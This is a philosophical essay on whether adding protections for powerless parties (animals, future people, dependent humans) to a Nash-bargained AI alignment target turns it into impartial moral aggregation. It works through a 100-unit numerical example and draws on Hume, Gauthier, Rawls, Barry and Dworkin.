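# Whether protecting the powerless turns a bargained AI target into impartial moral aggregation

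## What is a bargained AI target, and whom does it leave out?

An alignment target is whatever the builders of an AI system make it serve or pursue. It might be one person's wishes, a written set of principles or a compromise among people who disagree. A bargained target is the compromise that parties with different aims would reach, given what each could do without an agreement. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed such targets for powerful AI systems because they expect people to keep disagreeing about values, and a bargain gives each side a reason to accept a shared system anyway.

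A bargain benefits those who have something to offer or withhold. People who will live two centuries from now have neither, and the same is true of people so dependent on care that they can't work or cause trouble. Animals can't negotiate with anyone. Bargaining alone gives all of them nothing, so some designers add protections for them. Critics answer that the protected version no longer rests on bargaining at all, and is instead an ethical theory that its designers still call a bargain.

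### Why bargain over a target?

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, separate the normative dimension of alignment, which concerns the goal, from the technical one, which concerns training methods. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds the difficulties of finding out what people actually want and of coping when the target changes over time. Bargaining is an answer to the normative problem, but it does not remove the other two difficulties, since nobody can work out a fair deal between parties without knowing what they want.

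Even an AI system with only one user could have several different targets. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes alignment with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. A system that follows instructions literally may do something its user never meant, and one that protects her interests may refuse her requests. If the system has more than one user, its designers also have to decide whose instructions or interests it should follow.

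People want conflicting things, so almost nothing counts as "the values of humanity" if the phrase means what every individual wants at once. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) draws this conclusion and treats alignment as a negotiation among many principals, the people on whose behalf the system acts. It would be easier to build in one party's values, but Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, warns that such a system might optimise for the values of one subset of society and ignore everyone else's view of what is desirable or even safe. Lloyd prefers a bargain to the two better-known remedies, letting simulated representatives vote and averaging over the competing moral views.

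A strategic argument also explains why power influences the target. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI system together. Critch thinks it unrealistic to hope for an ethical principle so compelling that both would adopt it immediately. If the nations cannot agree on what the joint system should do, each can build its own, and the likely result is an arms race that leaves both less time to check that their systems are safe. Unless the shared system is attractive enough to each nation, it will never exist, and the question of whose values it ought to serve is moot. On this argument, the target needs the consent of parties that could leave and build their own system, but there is no reason given to seek anyone else's.

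### Dividing 100 units

The mathematics comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which treats bargaining as a situation in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. One small example will illustrate all the definitions.

Suppose there are 100 units of resources and three parties, A, B and C. If A and B fail to agree, they fight, which destroys 40 units and leaves A with 40 and B with 20. C has nothing throughout. Suppose too that A and B each care only about how many units they end up with, and that each additional unit is worth the same to them.

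The *feasible set* is the collection of all outcomes that the parties could bring about by agreeing. Here it contains every way of handing out up to 100 units among A, B and C. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if there is no agreement: 40 for A, 20 for B and 0 for C. The *Nash solution* is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the bargainers' gains over the disagreement point. If A ends up with *a* units and B with *b*, the quantity to maximise is

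(*a* − 40) × (*b* − 20).

Peace saves the 40 units that the fight would have destroyed, and those are all A and B have to gain. If A takes *x* of them, B takes at most 40 − *x*, so the product of their gains is at most *x*(40 − *x*). This is largest when *x* is 20, where it equals 400. Each therefore gains 20, which leaves A with 60 and B with 40.

| | Without agreement | Gain | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
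| A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroyed by conflict | 40 | | 0 |

Other divisions that look natural do worse by this measure. A 50-50 split gives A a gain of 10 and B a gain of 30, for a product of 300. If the stock is divided in the two-to-one ratio of the fallbacks, A gets about 67 and B about 33, and the product of their gains is about 356.

Nash derived the rule of multiplying the gains from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, and he proved that only this rule meets them. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists four. The parties should not settle on an outcome when another would be better for both (Pareto-optimality). Parties in mirror-image positions should get mirror-image results (symmetry). Changing the scale used to measure one party's satisfaction should not change the outcome (scale-invariance). Removing options that the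 parties would not have chosen anyway should not change their choice (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Nash also showed that when the parties have a common medium of exchange, such as money, the rule gives each bargainer the same profit, which is why A and B each gain exactly 20.

The best-known alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, drops the fourth condition and makes each party's gain proportional to the most it could have gained. In this example, A could gain at most 40, which would leave B with only its 20, and B could also gain at most 40. Their gains must therefore be equal, so the result is again 60 and 40.

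The disagreement point makes a large difference to the outcome. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and a fight would destroy 40 of them. If A could keep 50 units in a fight and B only 10, the Nash solution would be 70 and 30. If each could keep 30, it would be 50 and 50. The rule splits the gains from avoiding a fight evenly, so in the first case A has the same 40-unit advantage in the settlement as in a fight. The philosopher John Rawls described this sort of outcome as "to each according to his threat advantage", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*. The rule also doesn't take into account whether a unit would do more good in B's hands than in A's, because scale-invariance rules out that comparison. This distinguishes it from, for example, adding up everybody's welfare, which requires such comparisons.

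### Why C gets nothing

Many feasible outcomes give C ten units, or fifty. But the product does not include C, because C is not one of the bargainers, and every unit that went to C would come out of the 40 that A and B can share. C can neither add to those 40 units nor destroy any of them, so A and B would get nothing in return for giving C a share.

C gets nothing even though nobody in the example wishes C harm. The political philosopher Brian Barry argued similarly in *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989) that most of the suffering modern societies inflict on animals is incidental to the pursuit of "profit or publication", that is, to farming and research. C could also end up worse off than having zero units. The example measures only resources, and an AI system with a target indifferent to C could use A's 60 units in a way that hurts C badly, if that were the most efficient way to give A what A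 wants.

Philosophers call this difficulty the Vulnerability Objection. In the version in Eriksson's *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022), several people produce a surplus together, and one further person can contribute nothing of value to them. If justice is whatever the contributors would agree to for their mutual advantage, they owe that person no share. The rule behind this, which Eriksson calls the Contribution requirement, is that only those who add to the gains of cooperation may claim a part of them. Refraining from a nuisance also counts as a contribution, as when two musicians who live next door to each other take turns to practise and each keeps quiet while the other plays. So the bargain can leave out only people who have nothing useful to give and no nuisance to refrain from.

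Eriksson also notes that being unable to contribute is mostly a matter of degree. Few people can contribute nothing. More often, someone contributes less than she needs to take out, and a self-interested partner has reason to exclude her too. C, who contributes nothing, is the extreme case, which keeps the arithmetic in the example simple.

Several groups could be in C's position, and animals are the largest by number. They benefit humans by supplying food and labour, but humans can take these things without asking. Barry accepted that people can train some animals to observe constraints, but thought it would be "an indulgence in anthropomorphism" to see this as a reciprocal deal in which the animals behave in return for good treatment. People alive now can also do a great deal to future people, who can do nothing back. Severely dependent humans trouble the critics most. The Stanford Encyclopedia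 of Philosophy mentions the global poor alongside them, which seems right only for those whom the rich could neither trade with nor fear.

Some AI systems might belong on the list too. They would need to have interests, and *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) predicts that disagreement over whether any of them are conscious may be deep and hard to resolve. They would also need to be powerless, which we cannot assume.

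C is left out because A and B would gain nothing by finding out what it would accept, not because it is unable to sign. Eggers points out in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism* that the modern theories rely on a purely hypothetical agreement. The inability of infants and cows to give express consent therefore cannot be what excludes them, since we could still imagine what a cow would accept.

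All this assumes that A and B want units only for themselves. The philosopher David Gauthier called such preferences, held without concern for the other party's good, "non-tuistic". If A were fond of C, A might give C some of its 60 units or bargain on C's behalf, but C would then depend on A's affection.

### Three ways to protect C

Designers who do not want to leave C's fate to affection or luck have three main devices.

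A *trustee* is an agent who takes part in the bargain on C's behalf. With a trustee present, the bargainers' agreement has to provide for C's gain too. Barry suggested something similar when he proposed extending a hypothetical contract to representatives of all sentient beings, who would negotiate aboard Noah's Ark. But his representatives do not know which species they belong to, whereas a trustee in an ordinary bargain knows whom it represents and negotiates with parties who know how strong they are.

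A *guaranteed share* is a portion of the resources that C receives no matter what the bargainers agree to. In the example, someone sets aside C's units first, and A and B bargain over the rest. C doesn't need a say in the negotiation, but somebody has to decide the size of the share beforehand.

A *constraint* is a limit that removes some agreements from the feasible set, however much A and B might like them. Examples are a floor under C's welfare and a ban on certain harms. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes a target for AI systems that includes a protected welfare floor for existing moral patients (creatures whose welfare matters morally). Because the floor is for "existing" patients, it would cover animals alive today but apparently not people who are not yet born.

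### Two reasons to accept an agreement

For centuries, philosophers have used the idea of a social contract for two quite different purposes. The two approaches have confusingly similar names.

*Contractarian* theories descend from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who thought life without a common authority would be so violent that anyone would agree to escape it. Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the most complete modern version. People in these theories are mainly self-interested, and they accept moral limits for *mutual advantage*: each person is better off when everyone accepts the limits than with no agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes another contractarian, Jan Narveson, who gives two reasons to accept them: people are vulnerable to harm from others, and they can benefit from others' cooperation. C gives A neither reason, because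 C poses no danger and has no help to offer.

*Contractualist* theories descend from Rousseau and Kant and start from the equal moral status of persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, contractarians want to justify themselves to others because doing so gets others to cooperate, whereas contractualists want to do it for its own sake. Rawls built equality into the bargaining situation. The parties choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own abilities or social position, so each has to consider what it would be like to be any of the others. T. M. Scanlon's theory has no veil, so people know who they are. In his theory, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject.

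A contractarian can easily defend a division that gives A 60, B 40 and C nothing. A and B would get only 40 and 20 if they fought, and they don't need C's agreement. But someone behind a veil of ignorance would be reckless to accept this division, since they might turn out to be C. On Scanlon's test, C has a strong complaint, because C gets nothing while A and B could each give up a few units and still be far better off than if they had fought.

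This assumes that C counts. Scanlon grounds moral status in the capacity for rational agency. Rawls thought that people do not owe strict justice to creatures without a sense of justice, although he also held that cruelty to animals is wrong. So a contractualist who wants to protect animals needs a further argument for including them. Barry saw no reason in principle why contractualism could not cover them, and he meant his example of the passengers on the Ark to show how it could.

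Barry gave the division its standard form in *Theories of Justice*, where he sorted accounts of justice by whether they appeal to the advantage everyone gets from limits on self-interest or to impartiality. In the passage about the Ark, he wanted a sharp line between "a rational contract for mutual advantage and what can withstand impartial appraisal". His own view was impartial, and Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, traces it to three premises: human beings are fundamentally morally equal; anyone defending an inequality must be able to justify it to those who get least; and the fact that others are doing very well is no justification to people who do badly. None of these premises refers to what anyone could do in a fight. Wolff (1996) records that Barry later put a third model, justice as reciprocity, between the two. It keeps the mutual benefit but assumes that people also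 want to act fairly.

Writers on AI do not always follow these labels. Levine and colleagues call their approach contractualist, yet they describe a contract as something self-interested agents join because each expects to do better than it would with its best outside option. Philosophers call this mutual advantage. Levine and colleagues acknowledge in a note that one could use Scanlon's test instead.

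Suppose an AI system's target gives C ten units. The outcome alone doesn't show why C gets them, and the reason matters more than what we call the target. A and B may have agreed to this because it benefited them, or somebody may have decided that C's interests count and made A and B work around them. In the second case, the designers have relied on something other than mutual advantage, at least for those ten units. The obvious candidate is *impartial aggregation*, which means combining everyone's interests by a rule that ignores who holds power. When designers add a trustee, a guaranteed share or a constraint for the sake of those who have no power, is the target still a bargain, or has it become impartial aggregation?

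## What exactly is the objection, and where does it come from?

Suppose the designers of an AI system reserve ten of the 100 units for C and let A and B bargain over the other 90. A fight would still leave A with 40 and B with 20, so they now have 30 units to gain by agreeing instead of 40, and the Nash solution gives each of them 15. A ends up with 55, B with 35 and C with 10. In the *exclusion deal*, the agreement A and B would make if no one else were protected, A gets 60 and B gets 40. Reserving units for C therefore takes five from each of them and gives them nothing in return.

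### The argument in six steps

1. What justifies a bargain is that each party gains from it, compared with having no agreement.
2. Protecting C costs A and B something and brings them nothing.
3. So the gains to A and B cannot justify the protection, which needs some other justification.
4. That justification is a moral claim about C, for instance that C's suffering matters whether or not C has any power.
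5. A moral claim strong enough to protect C also determines how we should treat A and B.
6. So the bargain is idle. The moral claim has already fixed the target, and bargaining adds nothing.

Step 1 is close to a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, contract theories are distinctive because the agreement itself supplies the justification, with no appeal to a truth outside it. *Contractarianism and cooperation* (Stark 2009) gives an example in which the agreement is a bargain. Marty and Mary will receive $100 if they can agree how to divide it. Marty is desperate and Mary hardly cares, so she holds out for $75 and he accepts $25. On the bargaining view the terms are fine, because both are better off and no prior standard of justice applies. For the same reason, A and B do C no injustice by leaving it out, and a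 critic who calls the exclusion deal unjust is already using some other standard.

Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, reject step 1, arguing that a contract need not be an exchange. They trace the idea that it must be one to nineteenth-century law, which required each party to receive something in return, whereas older law asked only that the parties have sufficient cause to agree. They would model the social contract on building trust, which disabled people who cannot bargain can still do. This may well be a better theory of justice, but a target calculated with Nash's formula is an exchange, so step 1 describes it correctly.

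Step 2 is a factual claim, and it would be false if C turned out to be useful or if A and B already cared about it. Step 3 follows from the first two. Step 4 is then hard to avoid. If the designers protected C merely because they like animals, C would again depend on somebody's affection.

Most of the trouble is in step 5, which is ambiguous. The claim that nobody should have fewer than ten units applies to A and B as much as to C, but A and B would each have more than ten even if they fought, so they can still divide the other 90 however they like. The claim that everyone should have an equal share gives each of the three 33⅓ units and leaves nothing to negotiate. The critic needs a claim like the second to reach step 6, but a designer can protect C with one like the first.

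The critic can reply that the ten-unit floor must rest on some reason. If the reason is that suffering matters whoever suffers, why would it stop applying at ten units? A has 55 units, and giving C a few more of them might do C a great deal of good. So the designer needs a reason for protecting C that has a natural stopping point, which "Don't torture anything" seems to have but "Count everyone's interests" does not.

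A separate doubt about step 6 is that even if a moral theory fixed the correct share for everybody, a nation that could build its own AI system might still refuse to join, as in Critch's case of the two nations. A correct theory of justice would not change its decision. Bargaining could then contribute nothing to justifying the shares and still be the only way to get a shared system built.

### Three different complaints

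Someone who says that a protected bargain "isn't really a bargain" could mean that the powerful have lost their reason to sign (the *motivation* version), that the agreement no longer explains why the terms are right (the *justification* version), or that the bargaining adds nothing (the *redundancy* version). The six steps complete the justification version at step 4 and then continue to the redundancy version. They do not establish the motivation version.

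Whether A and B have a reason to sign depends on their alternatives. If the only alternative to 55, 35 and 10 is a fight, both should sign, since each gets 15 units more than by fighting. If they can make the exclusion deal instead, neither should sign. C's share is the same in both cases, so the motivation version depends on whether anyone can prevent the exclusion deal.

The justification version holds in both cases, because the gains to A and B do not explain why C gets ten units. The redundancy version fails in both, because bargaining still settles how A and B divide the rest. It would hold if the designers replaced the bargain with a moral rule that assigned 45 units to A, 35 to B and 20 to C. A and B would still have a reason to sign, because they would prefer this to a fight, but they would have nothing left to bargain over.

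Cases where the justification version fails but the motivation version holds are harder to find. Suppose A and B promise C ten units because they believe C can sabotage them, and then discover that it can't. They no longer have a self-interested reason to pay, but they did promise. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin points out in *The Original Position* that an actual contract is in itself a strong reason to hold someone to its terms, even if he misjudged his own interest when he signed.

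| Case | Do A and B have a self-interested reason to accept? | Does the agreement explain why C should get its share? | Does bargaining settle anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 35 and 10, and the only alternative is a fight | Yes | No | Yes |
| 55, 35 and 10, and the exclusion deal is available | No | No | Yes |
| A moral rule sets 45, 35 and 20, and the only alternative is a fight | Yes | No | No |
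| A and B promised C ten units by mistake | No longer | Yes | Yes |

An engineer worried about an arms race should care mostly about the first column of answers, while the philosophical dispute is mostly about the other two columns.

### Creatures too weak to resist

The most famous source of the objection is a thought experiment in David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume was trying to show that justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property and promises, exists only because it is useful. He described conditions in which he thought it would be useless and its rules would lapse. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours. People would not need to either if they cared about their neighbours as much as themselves. And shipwrecked people may grab whatever will keep them afloat without asking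 who owns it.

Hume then imagined a species living among us that is rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He concluded that the "laws of humanity" would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would not, properly speaking, owe them justice. They could own nothing against our will, and only our "compassion and kindness" would restrain us. He added that this is plainly our situation with animals.

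Two more of his examples are about people who looked powerless. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority over the American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that the same relation held between the two groups, and so to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. Men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, though he thought women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance. Leaving people out in cases like these may be a mistake even by the standard of mutual advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about agreements among men or among white people, since it is irrational to exclude people who can return benefits. Silvers and Francis add that false beliefs about biological inferiority helped to keep women and racial minorities out, and that correcting those beliefs lets them in as bargainers. Better information would not bring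 in everyone with a disability, or animals, and the objection is about those whom a well-informed bargainer would still leave out.

Hume accepted something like steps 2 to 4, with humanity as the other justification, but he would not have accepted step 5. A duty to treat weak creatures gently does not determine how the strong should divide property among themselves. Hume kept both the rules about gentle treatment and the rules about property, and gave them different origins.

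Is humanity enough for C? The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf thinks that a theory that denies the vulnerable all the advantages of justice is not a proper account of justice. His own version of mutual advantage allows, but does not require, rules that protect them. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, replies on Hume's behalf that obligations of humanity need not be weaker than obligations of justice. Drawing on Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Sugden argues that a father's duty to care for his children is as strict as a duty to repay a debt. Hume also held that the rich have a moral obligation to share their surplus with people in need, and in his day the law required every British parish to relieve its destitute inhabitants. On Sugden's reading, the two kinds of obligation arise from different feelings, but neither has more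 moral force.

This is a good defence of Hume, but it doesn't help the designer of a bargained target much. Hume was describing people who have humane feelings as well as an interest in keeping their property. An AI system built to carry out the exclusion deal would have the property rules without the feelings. Someone would have to add the humanity separately, and the critic is asking about that addition.

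Gauthier accepted that a morality built on mutual advantage would leave some out. His *Morals by Agreement* (1986) does require that nobody start bargaining from a position they bettered by making others worse off. But Sugden quotes Gauthier's admission that the resulting morality does not match all the "plain duties" people ordinarily recognise. Gauthier wrote that animals, the unborn and people with congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality."

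The sentence is uncomfortable, and Gauthier could easily have added a clause protecting everyone on the list. He left it out because he wanted to show that even someone who doubts morality has reason to accept moral limits, so he could not rely on a moral premise such as "C matters."

### Rawls on threat advantage

Rawls thought that bargaining from strength gives the wrong answer even for people who have something to bargain with. His example in *A Theory of Justice* (1999) is trial by combat, which ranks competing claims by who wins the fight. But people accept principles of justice to avoid appeals to force and cunning, so he denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice at all. He thinks a ranking has to depend on relevant facts about people, which do not include their capacity to intimidate others.

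Rawls takes his example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who in 1955 used game theory to divide evenings of playing time between two musicians. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke the piano. Matthew would rather they both played at once than neither did, while Luke prefers silence to the noise of both. Luke therefore suffers more if they fail to agree, so Braithwaite's method gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17. Rawls then makes Matthew a jazz drummer who does not mind whether Luke plays, and Luke a violinist who plays sonatas. Now the method allows Matthew to play whenever he likes. Rawls thinks this result is clearly wrong, and he attributes it to the method's lack of a starting point that is acceptable "from a moral point of view". He also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who holds that Nash's solution has a similar ethical defect.

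Luke can make a noise too, so he is not powerless, and Rawls's complaint therefore covers the division between A and B as well as the treatment of C. If C's weakness doesn't justify giving it nothing, then A's strength in a fight doesn't justify giving A 20 units more than B. This is the best support for step 5 I can draw from these writers' materials.

A designer can consistently keep the split of 55 and 35 if they protect C out of humanity, as Hume would, but not if they protect C because they think power is morally irrelevant.

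Rawls's remedy was the veil of ignorance, behind which the parties have "no basis for bargaining in the usual sense". This still leaves people not yet born at risk, because the parties know that they all belong to one generation and could agree to save nothing for their successors, who cannot retaliate. Rawls therefore changes the set-up to require the parties to choose principles that they would want earlier generations to have followed, and suggests making them, for example, heads of families who care about their descendants. He says openly, "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution."

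### Contracts that nobody signed

This admission leaves Rawls open to the redundancy charge. If he adjusts the imaginary contract until it gives the fair answer, it is hard to see what the contract contributes.

Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other, who is about to win, refuses. Perhaps the second player would have agreed before the game to throw in the hand if this happened. But the real argument for throwing it in is that doing so is fair, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing of substance. In another of Dworkin's examples, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

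Two other critics doubted that Rawls had described an agreement at all. Lyons (1974), in *The Nature of the Contract Argument*, observes that people behind the veil all reason alike from the same premises, which leaves no room for disagreement or bargaining. Rawls's argument is therefore a contract argument only "in the most attenuated sense". Hampton (1980), in *Contracts and Choices*, goes further, arguing that no contractual agreement does or should take place behind the veil, and that Rawls selects his principles by another procedure.

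These charges are weaker against a protected bargain than they look. Lyons and Hampton object to the veil, but A and B bargain without one, knowing who they are and wanting different things. Dworkin's point applies to any bargain that nobody has made, so it counts against a hypothetical exclusion deal as much as against one that protects C. A contractarian can also answer that the imaginary agreement is only a way of finding out what each party has reason to accept.

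Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, the fact that he would agree to a transfusion is relevant because it shows what he wants in his actual circumstances. An AI system that works out what A and B would accept today, given everything they know about themselves, is arguably closer to the doctor than to the buyer of the painting.

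He also makes a concession that matters more for step 6. The parties might know their own talents and tastes but negotiate under rules that forbid obviously unfair principles. Dworkin says that if it were then in everyone's interest to settle on a particular set of principles, that would count as an argument for them. A bargain under constraints has this structure. But he warns that if fairness alone rules out every alternative, self-interest plays no part in the argument. So a constraint makes the bargain redundant only to the extent that it settles what the parties would otherwise decide, and a ten-unit floor for C still leaves them 90 units to bargain over.

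### Exclude or abandon

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general dilemma for contractarians. If they need moral norms to set up the agreement, it is unclear what the agreement contributes. If they put no constraints on the starting position, people may get whatever they can extract by threats. When a party C is powerless, the target's designer must *exclude or abandon*: either exclude C and keep mutual advantage as the whole justification for the target, or protect C and abandon the claim that mutual advantage justifies all of it.

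Gauthier excluded the powerless from the bargain. Rawls abandoned mutual advantage as the basis for everyone's share, because he thought threats should not influence the division between the strong either. But a designer can abandon mutual advantage for C's ten units and keep it for the other 90, provided that the reason for protecting C doesn't also apply to those 90.

Even this smaller retreat has a drawback. Bargaining appealed to designers partly because the parties would not have to agree about ethics first. If A asks why it should give up five units for C, the answer is now a moral one, and A may not accept it. Two nations could reach the exclusion deal without discussing whether chickens matter, but to reserve a share for chickens, somebody has to decide that they do. The two nations may disagree about that as deeply as about anything else.

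## What do trustees, shares and constraints change in the calculation?

The ten units reserved for C were arbitrary. A trustee, a guaranteed share and a constraint each change a different part of Nash's calculation, and C's result depends on which part the designers change and on the numbers they choose. As before, there are 100 units to divide. A fight would leave A with 40, B with 20 and C with nothing, and the exclusion deal gives A 60, B 40 and C nothing.

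### Five designs for the same 100 units

Suppose C gets a trustee, who starts from what C would have in a fight, namely zero. The product to maximise now has three factors:

(*a* − 40) × (*b* − 20) × (*c* − 0), where *a* + *b* + *c* = 100.

A and B need 60 of the units to match their fallbacks, which leaves 40 to divide among the three parties as gains. A product of three numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so each party gains 40/3, or about 13.3. A ends up with 53.3, B with 33.3 and C with 13.3.

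Suppose instead that the designers appoint no trustee and reserve 13.3 units for C before A and B start bargaining. A and B have 86.7 units left, which is 26.7 more than their combined fallbacks, and they gain 13.3 each. The result is again 53.3 for A, 33.3 for B and 13.3 for C, so nobody could tell from the outcome whether the designers had used a trustee or a reserved share.

A floor shrinks the feasible set. If the designers rule out every agreement that leaves C with fewer than 20 units, A and B can share at most 80. That is 20 more than they would have after a fight, so each gains 10, leaving A with 50, B with 30 and C with 20.

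Without a trustee, a floor of 20 and a reserved share of 20 have the same effect. Floors and reserved shares differ once C also has a trustee. A floor of 10 would then change nothing, because the trustee already secures 13.3 for C. But if the designers reserve 10 units for C and let the trustee bargain for more, the gains total 30, each party gains 10, and C ends up with 20.

Reserving ten units is equivalent to crediting the trustee with a disagreement value of ten. Designers who think C is entitled to 20 units whatever happens might credit it with 20 instead. That leaves gains of 100 − (40 + 20 + 20) = 20 to split equally, so each party gains 6.7 and A, B and C end up with 46.7, 26.7 and 26.7. C does better than with a floor of 20, because a floor only stops C from falling below 20, while a credit of 20 also gives C an equal share of the gains. The credit is fictional, though, because a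 real fight would destroy 40 units and leave the other 60 with A and B.

The last design gives everyone a third, regardless of their fallbacks. A would get 33.3, less than the 40 it could get by fighting.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Exclusion deal | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Trustee with a disagreement value of 0 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| Reserved share of 13.3 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
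| Floor of 20 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Trustee credited with 20 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Equal thirds | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

### When the facts change

The trustee and the reserved share of 13.3 give the same result only for these particular fallbacks. If a fight would instead leave A with 30 and B with 10, the gains from peace rise to 60, and the trustee gets 20 units for C instead of 13.3. If a fight would destroy only ten units, leaving A with 50 and B with 40, the trustee gets 3.3. C's share therefore depends on how badly A and B would hurt each other, which is a strange basis for deciding how much a chicken gets. A reserved share stays at 13.3 in the first case, but in the second, A and B would rather fight than give up 13.3 units, since peace saves only ten.

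The trustee's result also depends on A's honesty. Critch notes that a party may exaggerate its fallback to get a higher priority in a shared AI system. Suppose A convinces everyone that it would keep 50 units in a fight, when it would really keep 40. If C has a trustee, the gains appear to be only 30 and the result is 60, 30 and 10, so B and C each lose 3.3 units because of the bluff. With a reserved share, the result is 58.3, 28.3 and 13.3, and B bears the whole loss.

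*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) proves a limit on what a better procedure could do about such bluffs. It considers two parties who know that an agreement is better for both but don't know each other's fallbacks. The possible agreements lie along a straight line, as divisions of 100 units do, and nobody can rule out any combination of the possible fallbacks. Under these conditions, no procedure that always reaches an efficient agreement can make a party's expected result depend on its true fallback. The intuition is easiest to see when the two fallbacks are unrelated. If claiming a strong fallback brought a better deal, everyone would claim one.

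If the designers can't verify anyone's strength, this is a reason to settle shares in advance, but the shares would still have to satisfy the strongest version of A that B thinks possible.

### Better than a fight, worse than leaving C out

C could get at most 40 units, which is everything that peace saves, before A or B would rather fight. If C gets *s* units, A and B share the rest and each gains (40 − *s*)/2, which is positive for any *s* below 40 and zero at 40. At that limit, A and B would have 40 and 20, just as in a fight, and C would have as much as A.

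A rejects equal thirds because of what B gets. C's share can't be the problem, since 40 is more than a third of the stock. If C took 33.3 units and A and B bargained over the other 66.7, A would get 43.3 and B 23.3, and both would prefer this to a fight. Giving C a third therefore leaves the deal acceptable, but applying the same principle between A and B makes A reject it. So extending the objection's moral claim from C to everyone makes a practical difference as well as a philosophical one.

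Compared with the deal that excludes C, A and B each lose half a unit for every unit C receives. They each lose 6.7 units if the trustee starts from zero, 10 under the floor of 20, and 13.3 if the trustee is credited with 20. All three designs still leave A and B better off than a fight would.

Whether these designs are mutually advantageous therefore depends on whether the exclusion deal is really available, as it did with the earlier deal of 55, 35 and 10.

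If A and B can get it without giving anything up, their disagreement values are really 60 and 40. That leaves no gains to divide, and they would not agree to give C anything.

In an intermediate case, A and B could evade the protection, but only by wasting 15 units, perhaps on building a second AI system in secret. They would then split the remaining 85 units into 52.5 for A and 32.5 for B. They would do better to comply with any reservation for C of less than 15 units. In general, the most they would accept for C is the amount they would waste by evading the protection, up to the 40 units at which they would rather fight. By this calculation, a ban that nobody enforces secures nothing for C, however strongly worded.

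### A veto that C does not have

A trustee who starts from zero has no threat or resources to bargain with, yet receives 13.3 units, because under the three-factor product anyone's refusal counts as a failure of the whole negotiation. The calculation therefore assumes that C's trustee can start a war between A and B by declining to sign, although in reality A and B could ignore the trustee and divide all 100 units between themselves.

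Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, make explicit the assumption in the ordinary Nash solution for three or more parties that individuals can walk away but smaller groups can't achieve anything together. They allow for groups that can. A group *blocks* a proposal if it could get more for every member on its own, and their solution maximises the Nash product over the proposals that no group would block. A and B would block 53.3, 33.3 and 13.3, because they can get 60 and 40 without C. They would also block any other proposal that gives C something, because they could divide C's part between them.

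The *core* is the set of allocations that no group can improve on for its members. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, define their solution as the core allocation with the largest product of payoffs. Okada, in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in General n-Person Cooperative Games*, similarly holds that no group should be able to gain by deviating from the Nash solution. The allocation that gives C 13.3 units does not meet this requirement.

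If C must get zero, one of the three factors is zero, so the product is zero however A and B divide the units, and maximizing it doesn't determine their division. We can get around this by supposing that C contributes a little. If A and B could secure only 95 units without C, they would block any proposal that gave C more than five, and the product would be largest with 57.5 units for A, 37.5 for B and 5 for C. As C's contribution shrinks towards zero, the result approaches 60, 40 and 0, which is the exclusion deal.

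If C's contribution grows instead, C gets all of it up to 13.3 units, and any further increase makes no difference. Giving C a trustee who starts from zero therefore has the same effect as pretending that A and B would lose at least 13.3 units by leaving C out.

Levine and colleagues wrote a fiction of this kind into one of their prompts. It instructs a language model to list everyone involved in a situation, simulate a negotiation among them for mutual benefit, and treat the conclusion as the moral response. The model must assume that all the stakeholders can take part, even if the story puts them elsewhere. This assumption restores the bargaining position that a neighbour on holiday has for the rest of the year, but it also invents one for a creature that never had any.

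Vohra and Ray also distinguish between what a party gets if nothing happens and what it could get by leaving. Their formula subtracts the first but treats the second only as a minimum. In support, they quote the economists Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, who argue that a threat to leave is credible only when the party would get more by leaving than by staying.

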